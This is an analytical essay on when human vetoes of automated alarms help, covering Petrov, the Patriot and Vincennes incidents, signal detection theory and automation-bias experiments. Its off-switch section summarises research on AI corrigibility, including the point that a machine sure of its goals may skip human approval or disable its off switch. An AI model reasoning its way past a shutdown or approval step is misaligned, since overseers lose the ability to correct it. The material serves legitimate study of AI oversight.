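On these occasions, officers checked with the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, and the sensors showed no attack. The procedure did not require anyone to judge whether the Soviet Union would start a war that day. Petrov's best argument would not have helped in 1979 anyway, because the displays showed the kind of massive attack he had learned to expect.

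The checks in 1979 and 1980 worked partly because the sensors were right and the errors arose in the computers or communications behind them, so going back to the sensors exposed the mistake. In 1983 the error began with what the sensor detected, so checking Cosmos 1382 again would only have shown more sunlight. Petrov needed a different kind of sensor, and the telescope was the only one he had that could have shown a missile in time.

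American planners relied on two kinds of sensor, since a fault or natural effect that causes a false alarm in an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment. Geography made this much harder for the Soviet Union, whose radars would have detected the warheads only late in their flight. For perhaps 20 minutes there was little other evidence to check the satellite warnings against, and Petrov had to make both of his reports in the first few minutes.

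The American method also had a weakness. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which included how likely an attack seemed in the current political situation. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. During a severe crisis, one false sensor report combined with general alarm could therefore have met the standard, even though the tension did not show whether missiles were in the air. Petrov was protected from a similar error by his low opinion of the war scare.

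### Why only some refusals become famous

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the Soviet Union or the United States. Every warning of one has therefore been false, and there is no record of how officers respond to a true one. If the missiles reported to Petrov had been real, telling the duty officer that the alarm was false would have been a disastrous mistake, and his doubts about a new computer would have looked like negligence.

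A second kind of selection affects which correct dismissals we hear about. Petrov's became known because Votintsev disclosed it, because Petrov was willing to talk, and because the story centred on one man. The officers who cancelled the alarm of January 1978 were also right, even though the false attack had already reached the General Staff. Few people have heard of them, or of the Americans who checked the sensors in 1979 and 1980. If we studied only the famous case, we would probably overrate individual courage and underrate ordinary procedure.

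Petrov believed that the outcome depended on who was on duty. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, who were trained to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack. That may be true of the people he knew, but other Soviet officers did question their equipment. Podvig describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one, at division level, obeyed and put its unit on alert, while the rest recognised the order as an error. If the order had been genuine, the same response would have left nearly all of those units unprepared.

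## When a veto is worth having: evidence, base rates and the cost of each error

Habitually refusing to act on alarms prevents some disasters and allows others. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how often the alarms are true and how serious each kind of mistake is. A short calculation shows how these factors combine and when a human veto can improve on the machine's decision.

### The rule for firing

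Suppose an officer believes that a target is hostile with probability p. Holding fire against an enemy costs M, and firing on a friend costs F, in whatever units the officer uses to compare the two. A correct choice costs nothing. On average, holding fire then costs pM and firing costs (1 − p)F, so the officer should fire if

pM > (1 − p)F.

Equivalently, the officer should fire when p is greater than F / (M + F). With equal costs, the threshold is one half. If losing the ship would be four times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft, the threshold falls to one fifth, and the officer should fire at some targets that are probably harmless. If shooting down an innocent aircraft would be nine times as bad as losing the ship, the officer should fire only when more than 90% sure that the target is hostile.

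M and F are value judgements, and superiors often make them for the officer. The order that American ships in the Gulf should not absorb a first attack in effect raised M. It lowered how sure a captain needed to be that a contact was hostile before firing, but it did not make any contact more likely to be hostile.

Evidence changes p, and the change is easiest to calculate in odds. The odds after a piece of evidence are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the target is hostile than if it is friendly. If one contact in five is hostile, the odds of a hostile contact are 1 to 4, and a report that is four times as likely for an attacker as for an airliner makes them even.

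### When the operator sees only the alarm

Suppose the operator knows only that the machine has labelled a target hostile. Then p is the share of such alarms that are true, which is the same for every alarm. Under the rule, the operator therefore fires either at every target labelled hostile or at none.

Approving some alarms and refusing others cannot help, because the operator has no way to pick the right ones. If approving every alarm would do 2 units of harm and refusing every alarm would do 9, approving a random half would do 5.5 on average. Any such mixture falls between the two fixed policies, so it cannot beat the better one. A commander can adopt the better policy in advance without a veto, by choosing override mode if approving everything does less harm or leaving the battery's launchers on standby if refusing everything does.

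A more detailed display does not by itself make a veto useful. If the screen shows how confident the computer is, the operator can approve the confident alarms and refuse the doubtful ones, but a programmer could have written the same rule into the software. The operator's veto can add something only if the operator knows or notices something that the software does not use.

A veto can help even when the operator and the system have the same radar data. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, so an operator who could see a track's speed and height, and who knew which missiles Iraq owned, might have classified it better. Knowing the consequences of an error can also help. An operator who learns that the troops behind the battery have moved away has a reason to demand a higher probability that a track is hostile before firing.

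### Patriot's eleven engagements

By Hawley's count, American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That 18% error rate prompted Major General Vane to ask for the human-factors assessment.

Suppose a crew had to approve or refuse each of the 11 engagements, and that missing a missile was as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Approving all of them would have led to 2 errors, and refusing all of them would have led to 9. A crew with no further information should therefore have approved every engagement, even knowing that nearly one in five would be a mistake.

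Suppose the crew also has a check, some further evidence that flags certain targets as probably friendly, and can refuse to fire whenever it does. If the check flags 90% of friendly aircraft and 5% of missiles, the crew would on average shoot down 0.2 friendly aircraft and let 0.45 missiles through. The total cost would be 0.65, so the veto is well worth having.

With a weaker check that flags 50% of friendly aircraft and 20% of missiles, the crew would, on average, shoot down one friendly aircraft and let 1.8 missiles through. That makes 2.8 errors, more than if they approved every engagement, so they should ignore the check.

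A flag from the weak check lowers the probability that the target is a missile from 82% to 64%. That is still above one half, so firing is the better decision with or without the flag. A flag justifies a refusal only if it is more than 4.5 times as likely for a friend as for a missile, because there were 4.5 missiles for every friend. The ratio is 18 for the strong check and 2.5 for the weak one.

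These results depend heavily on the assumption of equal costs. The table below keeps the cost of a missed missile at 1 and varies the cost of hitting a friend.

| Cost of hitting a friend | Approve all | Refuse all | Follow the weak check | Follow the strong check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 9 | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.8 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 11.8 | 2.45 |

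The weak check is worth following only in the third row. It helps when shooting down a friendly aircraft is between 1.8 and 7.2 times as bad as missing a missile. Below that range the crew should approve every engagement whatever the check shows, and above it they should refuse every one.

In the top row even the strong check does harm. Someone could reasonably have assumed those values in 2003. The coalition wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude partly because it was worried about chemical warheads, according to the Defense Science Board. Anyone who thought a missed missile could be ten times as bad as a lost aircraft had a coherent reason to teach crews to engage without stopping to check.

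Checking also takes time, and some missiles may get through if the strong check delays every launch. If both kinds of error count equally, the check prevents a net 1.35 errors, but a crew that follows it still has to shoot down about 8.5 of the nine missiles. If the delay lets roughly one in six of those through, the check no longer reduces the total number of errors.

### Information that cannot change the decision

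Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove the general result behind the table in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. The value of consulting the person equals the average loss from taking the machine's preferred action instead of the best action given the person's information. That value is zero if nothing the person could report would move the probability across the threshold for acting. Their proof has passed the proof checker Lean.

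They also tested the idea with a computer model and five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. The radiologists' readings improved the model's predictions considerably. When the two kinds of error were equally harmful, the readings that improved a prediction also tended to be the ones that were useful for the decision, in all 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition.

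Shah and colleagues then treated a false positive as five times as bad as a missed case, which raised the threshold to five sixths. In 18 of the 25 pairings, the readings had no estimated value for any image. Even among the 10% of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, about 97% of the readings had none. The readings were as informative as before, but they seldom moved the probability past the new threshold.

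So an operator may be right to doubt a label strongly and still have no reason to refuse to fire. This makes the disagreement about Vincennes more precise. If Admiral Crowe was right, no likely report from the crew could have lowered the probability that the aircraft was hostile below Captain Rogers's threshold for firing, so the reports had no value for the decision. If General Crist was right, the false report of a descent may have raised that probability above the threshold.

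A signal can also be worth much more or much less to somebody who already has another one, as Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They measure a signal's value by how far it can reduce the expected loss below that of the best constant action, which is also the baseline in the Patriot example.

If two copies of the weak check err independently, they will agree in flagging 25% of friends and 4% of missiles. The ratio, 6.25, exceeds the break-even point of 4.5. With equal costs, a crew that refuses only when both checks flag a target reduces the cost from 2 to 1.86. The gain is small, but either check alone would give none.

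If the second check merely repeats the first, two flags are no better than one. A crew that mistakes the repetition for confirmation will refuse because of it, and the cost goes back up to 2.8. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, a person who sees a weak machine's recommendation can decide worse than one who never sees it, even though the recommendation is informative. The crew of Vincennes and the Patriot units near Karbala probably made the same mistake in favor of firing, by treating repeated reports of a threat as confirmation.

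### What the Patriot figures leave out

Nobody had these figures during the war, because they depend on investigators' later work to identify each target. The sample is also very small, at 11 engagements with two mistakes. If every engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%.

The larger problem is that the figures count only engagements, but a crew deciding whether to refuse needs figures for all alarms. They leave out every track at which a crew declined to fire, such as the fifteen apparent missiles that Riggs's sources believed were friendly aircraft. Adding those fifteen gives 9 true alarms and 17 false ones. Approving everything would then produce 17 errors and refusing everything 9, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, a crew with no other information should have refused every time.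 The example shows how to value a veto, but it can't settle what the Patriot crews should have done.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and the Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units from five countries were watching the sky, so they may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If an error has a one-in-a-million chance of happening per observation, two million observations will produce two such errors on average, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

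Suppose Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in a thousand. There would have been 41 false alarms and nine real missiles, so more than four alarms in five would have been false, even though most people would call such a system reliable.

Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. An operator who had repeatedly watched the system handle friendly aircraft correctly had good evidence that it rarely mistook one for a missile. But somebody deciding whether to fire needs the error rate per alarm rather than per aircraft, and two of the 11 engagements were mistakes.

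### Skill and threshold

Two officers may respond differently to the same alarm because one is better at telling true alarms from false ones, or because one demands more evidence before acting. Psychologists and engineers who study decisions on uncertain evidence use signal detection theory to measure these separately. Sensitivity is the ability to tell true alarms from false ones, and the criterion is the amount of evidence at which a person acts.

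The usual measure of sensitivity is d′, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives as z(H) − z(F). Here H is the hit rate, the share of real signals the person responds to, and F is the false-alarm rate (not the cost F used above). The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve.

Imagine two captains who are equally good at telling attackers from airliners, each with a d′ of 2. The first has a low criterion and fires at 93% of attackers and 31% of airliners. The second has a high criterion and fires at 50% of attackers and 2% of airliners. The second captain will look like the better judge if we consider only airliners, but will also fail to fire at half of all attackers.

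The best criterion for firing depends on the base rate of real targets and on how bad each error is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) calculates the expected value of a criterion by adding up the payoffs of its four possible outcomes, each weighted by how often it occurs. For a weapon, this again gives the rule that the evidence must favour a hostile target by a factor greater than the odds against one, multiplied by the harm of hitting a friend divided by the harm of missing an enemy. If one object in five is a real target and hitting a friend is two thirds as bad as missing an enemy, the evidence must favour a target by a factor of more than 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7.

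Petrov put the chance of a real attack at roughly even. At even odds, the rule depends only on which error would be worse. He thought that starting a nuclear war would be the worse mistake, so he should have refused, and he did. A captain with the same even odds, under orders that made missing an attacker four times as bad as a mistaken shot, should have fired. The two might have been equally good at reading evidence and differed mainly in their thresholds for acting.

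Petrov's decision depended on his estimate as well as his threshold. He put the chance of a real attack as low as one half because he had reasons to doubt the alarm. An officer who trusted the computer more might have put it at 95%, and would then have needed to consider a false report 19 times as bad as a missed attack before refusing to report one.

One correct refusal does not show that an officer can tell false alarms from true ones. A careless officer might refuse every alarm, while a careful one studies the evidence and refuses 90% of false alarms and 10% of true ones. If both were equally likely to be on duty, a correct refusal is slightly more likely to have come from the careless officer. A true alarm would distinguish them much better, because the careless officer would always refuse it and the careful one would refuse it only 10% of the time. Lynn and colleagues note that researchers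 calculate sensitivity and criterion from a series of decisions. There is no true nuclear alarm on record, so nobody can calculate an officer's hit rate, which is the share of true alarms the officer accepts.

### Influence and value

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer used the same theory to ask how much a person contributes to an automated weapon's decisions. In the paper, a computer labels each object as a target or a non-target, and an operator with a separate source of information authorises or aborts the engagement. They measure the operator's share of responsibility by how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the computer's label is known. If the label always predicts whether the weapon fires, the share is zero.

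Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the computer is. When the operator and computer value the outcomes in the same way, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% once the computer is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and it is close to zero at three times. The operator still has full authority to refuse but seldom has good reason to do so. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

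In their model, approval mode and override mode can give the operator exactly the same share because the operator considers every case and always answers in time. The modes differ again when a distracted crew has a minute to decide.

The operator's share measures how much the operator influences decisions. Whether that influence improves the results depends on the calculation of costs. In one example, the computer is three times as sensitive as the operator, whose share is under 10%. If the operator's criterion is more than ten times higher or lower than the computer's, the share rises to between 40% and 50%, even though the operator has learned nothing new about the targets and is only applying different values. An operator who ignored the computer and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

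### The off-switch game

Researchers working on how to control artificial intelligence have studied the same problem from the machine's side, asking when it has reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known model. In it, a robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

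Suppose the robot estimates that its action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human knows which case it is, and always allows the good action and blocks the bad one, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, even with an 80% chance that the action is good.

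Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the value of the information in the human's choice, so it disappears if that choice carries none. Waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, if the human approves everything, and only 2 if the human decides by coin toss.

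Between these extremes, the case for waiting weakens gradually as human error increases. If the human is wrong a fraction e of the time in both cases, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should stop waiting once the human is wrong more than a third of the time. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

A robot that is certain about what the human wants gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and has a reason not to wait if the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore favour machines that are uncertain about their goals, but they note that a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants will be less useful. The model is also limited because it treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about the goal. With other sources, the robot might disable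 its off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

### When the person knows less than the machine

In the original off-switch game, the human knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. The human and the machine still want the same outcome, and the human is still rational.

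The machine can always wait for the human without losing anything if the human has all the relevant information it has, and it never needs to wait if it has all the relevant information the human has. Both results hold even when neither has complete information. The second is close to the earlier result about an operator who sees only the alarm, since in both cases the human has nothing to add.

The cases in between are harder to predict, because a request for approval can carry information. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only the assistant can see the type of code. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and the payoff from not running it is 0.

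| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person can see only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask, and for the person to approve when the version begins with 2 and refuse when it begins with 1. This plan gives an average payoff of 1.

Then the person learns the full version number. The two can now get an average payoff of 8/6 if the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. Continuing to ask every time might seem natural, since the person is better informed, but it would give an average of only 7/6.

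The improvement comes from one square of the table, code A on version 1.0. If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 who does not know the type of code has to refuse, because code B would do serious damage. This refusal also blocks code A, which would have been worth +1. If the assistant asks only about code B, the person can refuse it and code A still runs. Code A then also runs on version 1.1, where it does harm, but a person with version 1.1 who cannot tell the types apart would have approved both anyway, so the outcome there is no worse.

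Garber and colleagues show that giving a machine less information, or letting it send the person more messages, can make it defer to the person less often. When the two follow the best joint plan, more information never lowers the payoff. Less deference is therefore not in itself a loss in the model, but they warn that a payoff function may leave out things people care about.

The benefit of selective asking depends on the person understanding what a request means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse, but its supervisor knows only that such moves are hazardous 30% of the time. A safe move is worth +430 to the supervisor and a hazardous one −840, so the move looks worth +49 on average to the supervisor.

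A supervisor who treats a request for approval as routine will therefore approve. Asking also has a drawback, so the robot has no reason to ask, and the shelf comes down. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the supervisor knows from the request alone to stop the move. Tong suggests making requests scarce so that each one is informative. Patriot in approval mode needed approval for every engagement, so a request gave the crew no information about which labels were doubtful.

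*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Oversight takes effect only if the machine has asked, so the human cannot stop a machine that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that benefits from acting more independently cannot make the human worse off by doing so. The conditions include a particular alignment between the two sides' incentives and a penalty to the machine for asking. Overman and Bayati present these conditions as requirements for designers to build in, without assuming that they hold naturally.

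*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) focuses on the off switch itself. Using an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, it sets out goals that are sufficient to keep a machine open to correction. It defines an off switch as working if the machine ends up off whenever it waits and the human refuses.

### Where the comparison with Patriot fails

Patriot had no aims, so none of these incentives applied to it. It could not have decided to take its own launchers off standby to avoid a refusal. The robot in the off-switch game chooses whether to act or wait for a person, but Patriot's designers and commanders made that choice for it. The designers wrote the criteria for classifying a track, and the commanders chose between automatic and semi-automatic operation.

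A commander who chooses approval mode is betting that enough of the crew's refusals will spare friendly aircraft to justify the missiles that get through. Garber and colleagues' version fits this choice better than the original, because a Patriot crew could identify what was in the sky with no more certainty than the computer could. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information that the computer had not already used, so a commander who trusted the computer's criteria would have gained almost nothing by waiting for the crew's approval. The mistake was to trust those criteria, which were too broad.

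Two other assumptions in Garber and colleagues' game fit air defence badly. The game has no penalty for waiting, but a Patriot crew that waited could lose the chance to stop a missile. The players also share the same payoffs, whereas in 2003 the Army chose the mode, and an Army commander whose troops were under the path of a missile might have put very different values on M and F from an airman flying home through a battery's field of fire.

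## Trust, expectation and time pressure: what experiments show about operators

The calculations above assume operators who weigh every piece of evidence correctly. Real operators often don't, and time pressure does not always make them worse in the expected way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave pathology experts ten seconds to judge an image with a computer's help. The experts relied on the computer more than they did without a time limit, but they were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement because of its mistakes. This happened in about 7% of assessments with or without the limit.

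Writers on the three incidents explain such mistakes with at least four ideas: automation bias, complacency, scenario fulfilment and loss of skill. These ideas are easy to confuse because any of them can lead a person to approve something they should have stopped.

### Four explanations for a bad approval

Automation bias, the habit of following a machine instead of checking other information, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person carries out a wrong instruction from the machine, and in an error of omission, they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. If automation bias causes these errors, most of them should disappear when the same person does the same task without the machine.

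A complacent operator with several tasks checks the automated one too rarely because it has never given trouble. This can lead to errors of omission, but the operator may also be lucky for years, or happen to glance at the right gauge and deal with a fault. To detect complacency, researchers therefore have to compare how often people check with how often they should.

Scenario fulfilment is the misreading of new data to fit a belief. It can happen without a machine's advice, and the misreading can contradict what the machine displays. An experimenter could isolate it by showing all participants the same display and telling only half of them to expect an attack.

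People who only supervise a machine may also lose the skill to do the work themselves. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, group the problems of supervising into skill decay and loss of situational awareness, which means losing track of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. Switching the machine off distinguishes skill decay from automation bias, because a biased operator does better without the bad advice, while an out-of-practice operator does worse than colleagues who kept working by hand.

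Hawley and colleagues also reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, which corresponds to approval mode, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, which corresponds to override mode, the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion. At both levels the computer has already reduced the options to one, so the operator can lose track of the situation.

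### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias came from aviation research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

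The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table gives the averages per student.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

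The aid improved the overall score but also caused mistakes that unaided students hardly ever made. A student who followed it without checking anything would have scored 88, almost exactly what the aided students scored. On average, they caught 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors and responded wrongly to about five of its 88 correct prompts, so the errors they caught barely outnumbered the ones they added. They still had some ability to tell wrong instructions from right ones. They declined 35% of the wrong instructions and failed to carry out only 6% of the right ones, and some of those failures may have been slips.

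Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related trial in which professional pilots were no more careful. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the aircraft's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

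Skitka next tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The second member of each pair shared the monitoring and did multiplication problems in spare moments. Having a partner reduced neither kind of error, so adding a second person to a chain of approval may give less protection than it appears to. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, and telling students that they must verify had no statistically reliable effect. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how they arise followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

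### Failing to look, and preferring to act

People who follow a wrong instruction may have dismissed the contrary evidence or never looked at it. Skitka used written scenarios to find out which. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were, with figures that varied between questions, and chose which engine to shut down.

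Participants generally followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. Skitka concluded that people do not discount evidence because a machine contradicts it. In the simulator, participants had failed to look for that evidence.

In two further scenarios, participants preferred acting to doing nothing. In one, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor where either the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed, while the other source indicated that all was well. The average scores imply that students followed the source indicating a shutdown about 68% of the time, whichever it was. The preference was stronger when a real fault could have released radiation.

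Skitka calls this an action bias, but it may be partly sensible. Under the previous section's rule for firing, fairly weak evidence can justify a shutdown, because a needless one wastes only some electricity and money. Shooting at an aircraft is a different kind of action, so an air defence crew might not share this preference for acting. But holding back can also seem riskier during an exchange of fire.

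### Checking a computer against the clock

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that urgency makes this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation for urgent decisions.

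The pathology experiment examined the effect of time pressure more closely. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown to them. In each round they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

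The AI's advice reduced the experts' average error. But Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often people ended up on the wrong side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times in 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were from the right side to the wrong one, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In those 38 cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases this difference is only suggestive. Everyone worked unaided first and nobody repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 switches may reflect experts being inconsistent from one fortnight to the next.

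The countdown raised reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. Relying on it more was sensible, because the countdown made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate while the AI remained as accurate as before. Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting earlier findings, with people depending more on automation under time pressure in one study and less in another.

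The effort needed to disagree may matter as much as the time available. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, accepting each one or flagging it as wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A Patriot crew faced a similar imbalance when it could approve a launch at its own console but had to call headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio to question one.

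Laboratory error rates probably overstate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four studies without it had experts doing tasks from their own field. Where experts on familiar tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. Five of the nine studies with evidence of bias used online workers who had no stake in the answers and earned more by hurrying.

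### Civilians and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) is the largest test in a military setting, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

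In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at judging when to accept the algorithm's advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and the academy's teaching about AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

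The timing of the surveys could also explain the result. The civilians had answered by mid-2023 and the cadets in May 2025, and in between, many people had gained everyday experience of AI and its mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers answering a questionnaire for a little course credit, under far less pressure than a crew that thinks a missile is coming. Still, if teaching can improve people's trust in a machine, it can presumably damage it too, and Patriot crews before 2003 had learned to trust the software without learning how it failed.

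### When following the machine is reasonable

A defender of the operators could argue that much of this is not bias. As calculated in the previous section, someone with no further evidence should often approve everything a fairly reliable machine proposes. Even when further evidence exists, looking for it takes attention from other work. An experimenter who plants a dozen errors and counts how many people follow them may only be measuring the mistakes that come with a good policy. Skitka's aided students did, after all, outscore the others.

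To separate bias from good sense, an experiment has to establish what else the person could have known and how hard it would have been to find out. Skitka's written scenarios put both sources on the page, so participants had nothing to look up, and the supposed preference for the computer disappeared. This favours the defence, since it suggests that people don't overrate machines as such.

The simulator results are harder to excuse, because the aided students did not steer measurably better than the unaided ones. Checking a gauge meant looking away from the joystick task for a moment, so checking less might have been reasonable if it had improved their steering. The unaided students had the same joystick task and missed only 3% of the critical events.

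*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention among several tasks in a flight simulation, one of them automated, and assigns a penalty to each person's departure from it. The best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with consistently reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, at least at first. They had no good reason to check less, so it is fair to call them complacent.

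The pathology experiment cannot settle whether the experts gave the AI's estimate too much weight. Rosbach and colleagues treat the estimate's pull as a bias, but their experts moved about halfway toward it, which is about how far research they cite suggests a person should generally move toward honest, independent advice.

Together, the experiments suggest that accepting a machine's answer is often reasonable, and that the usual mistake is to stop looking when good contrary evidence is easy to find. Whether "automation bias" describes an incident therefore depends heavily on what evidence the operator could have found.

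### The Patriot crews

Automation bias describes the Army's naive trust in Patriot, which Hawley criticises, but it explains the decision to fire on the Tornado less convincingly. Skitka's students could check a gauge that was always right, whereas the Patriot crew had no equivalent in their control station. They had no IFF reply, no wider air picture and about a minute to decide. Even an unbiased crew might well have fired. The people who had seen the software misclassify tracks in tests, years before the war, did have the time and evidence to question it.

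Near Karbala, the tactical director gave an order that released the missiles before anyone could check the track's speed. By Hawley's account, the director's mistake was a confusion about modes, which Skitka lists separately from automation bias. That confusion is closer to the loss of situational awareness that Hawley and colleagues describe.

Complacency is a poor explanation for what these crews did, despite General Vane's remark about 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom. Complacent crews miss things, and these crews noticed the tracks and acted on them. Skill decay is also doubtful, because crews who had practised mainly fast drills may never have learned to judge an ambiguous track in the first place.

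### The crew of Vincennes

Aegis never identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, so the Vincennes crew had no correct identification to reject. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis did make this identification and that the crew rejected it. They present the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

Automation bias is an equally poor description, since the false reports of a descent contradicted what the displays showed. The remaining explanation is scenario fulfilment, which Rear Admiral Fogarty suggested and which the experiments support only indirectly. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about anchoring, in which an initial figure, even an irrelevant one, draws people's later estimates toward it. In the pathology experiment, anchoring was stronger under the countdown. The early label "F-14" could therefore plausibly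 have influenced how a hurried crew judged everything that followed.

But anchoring moves an estimate part of the way toward a number. Reporting that an aircraft is diving while the display shows it climbing is a larger and different kind of error, and none of these experiments asked people to read out figures that contradicted their fears during a gun battle. Scenario fulfilment is still a reasonable guess about one man's state of mind.

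The captain's air adviser relayed those reports without checking them. His mistake looks more like the ones Skitka's students made with their gauges, except that his source was a colleague. Her finding that pairs did no better than individuals makes his mistake less surprising.

The nearest thing to automation bias that morning may have occurred on another ship, USS Sides. If Cox's explanation is correct, Commander Carlson stayed silent because he deferred to a machine whose display he could not see.

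### Petrov's training

Stanislav Petrov is often cited as an expert who knew better than to trust a computer, and the experiments make this plausible. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the people who knew most about AI were not the ones who relied on it too much. After allowing for differences in confidence, the pathologists with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI less than those with under five, by about 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. Petrov had comparable experience of the warning system's software.

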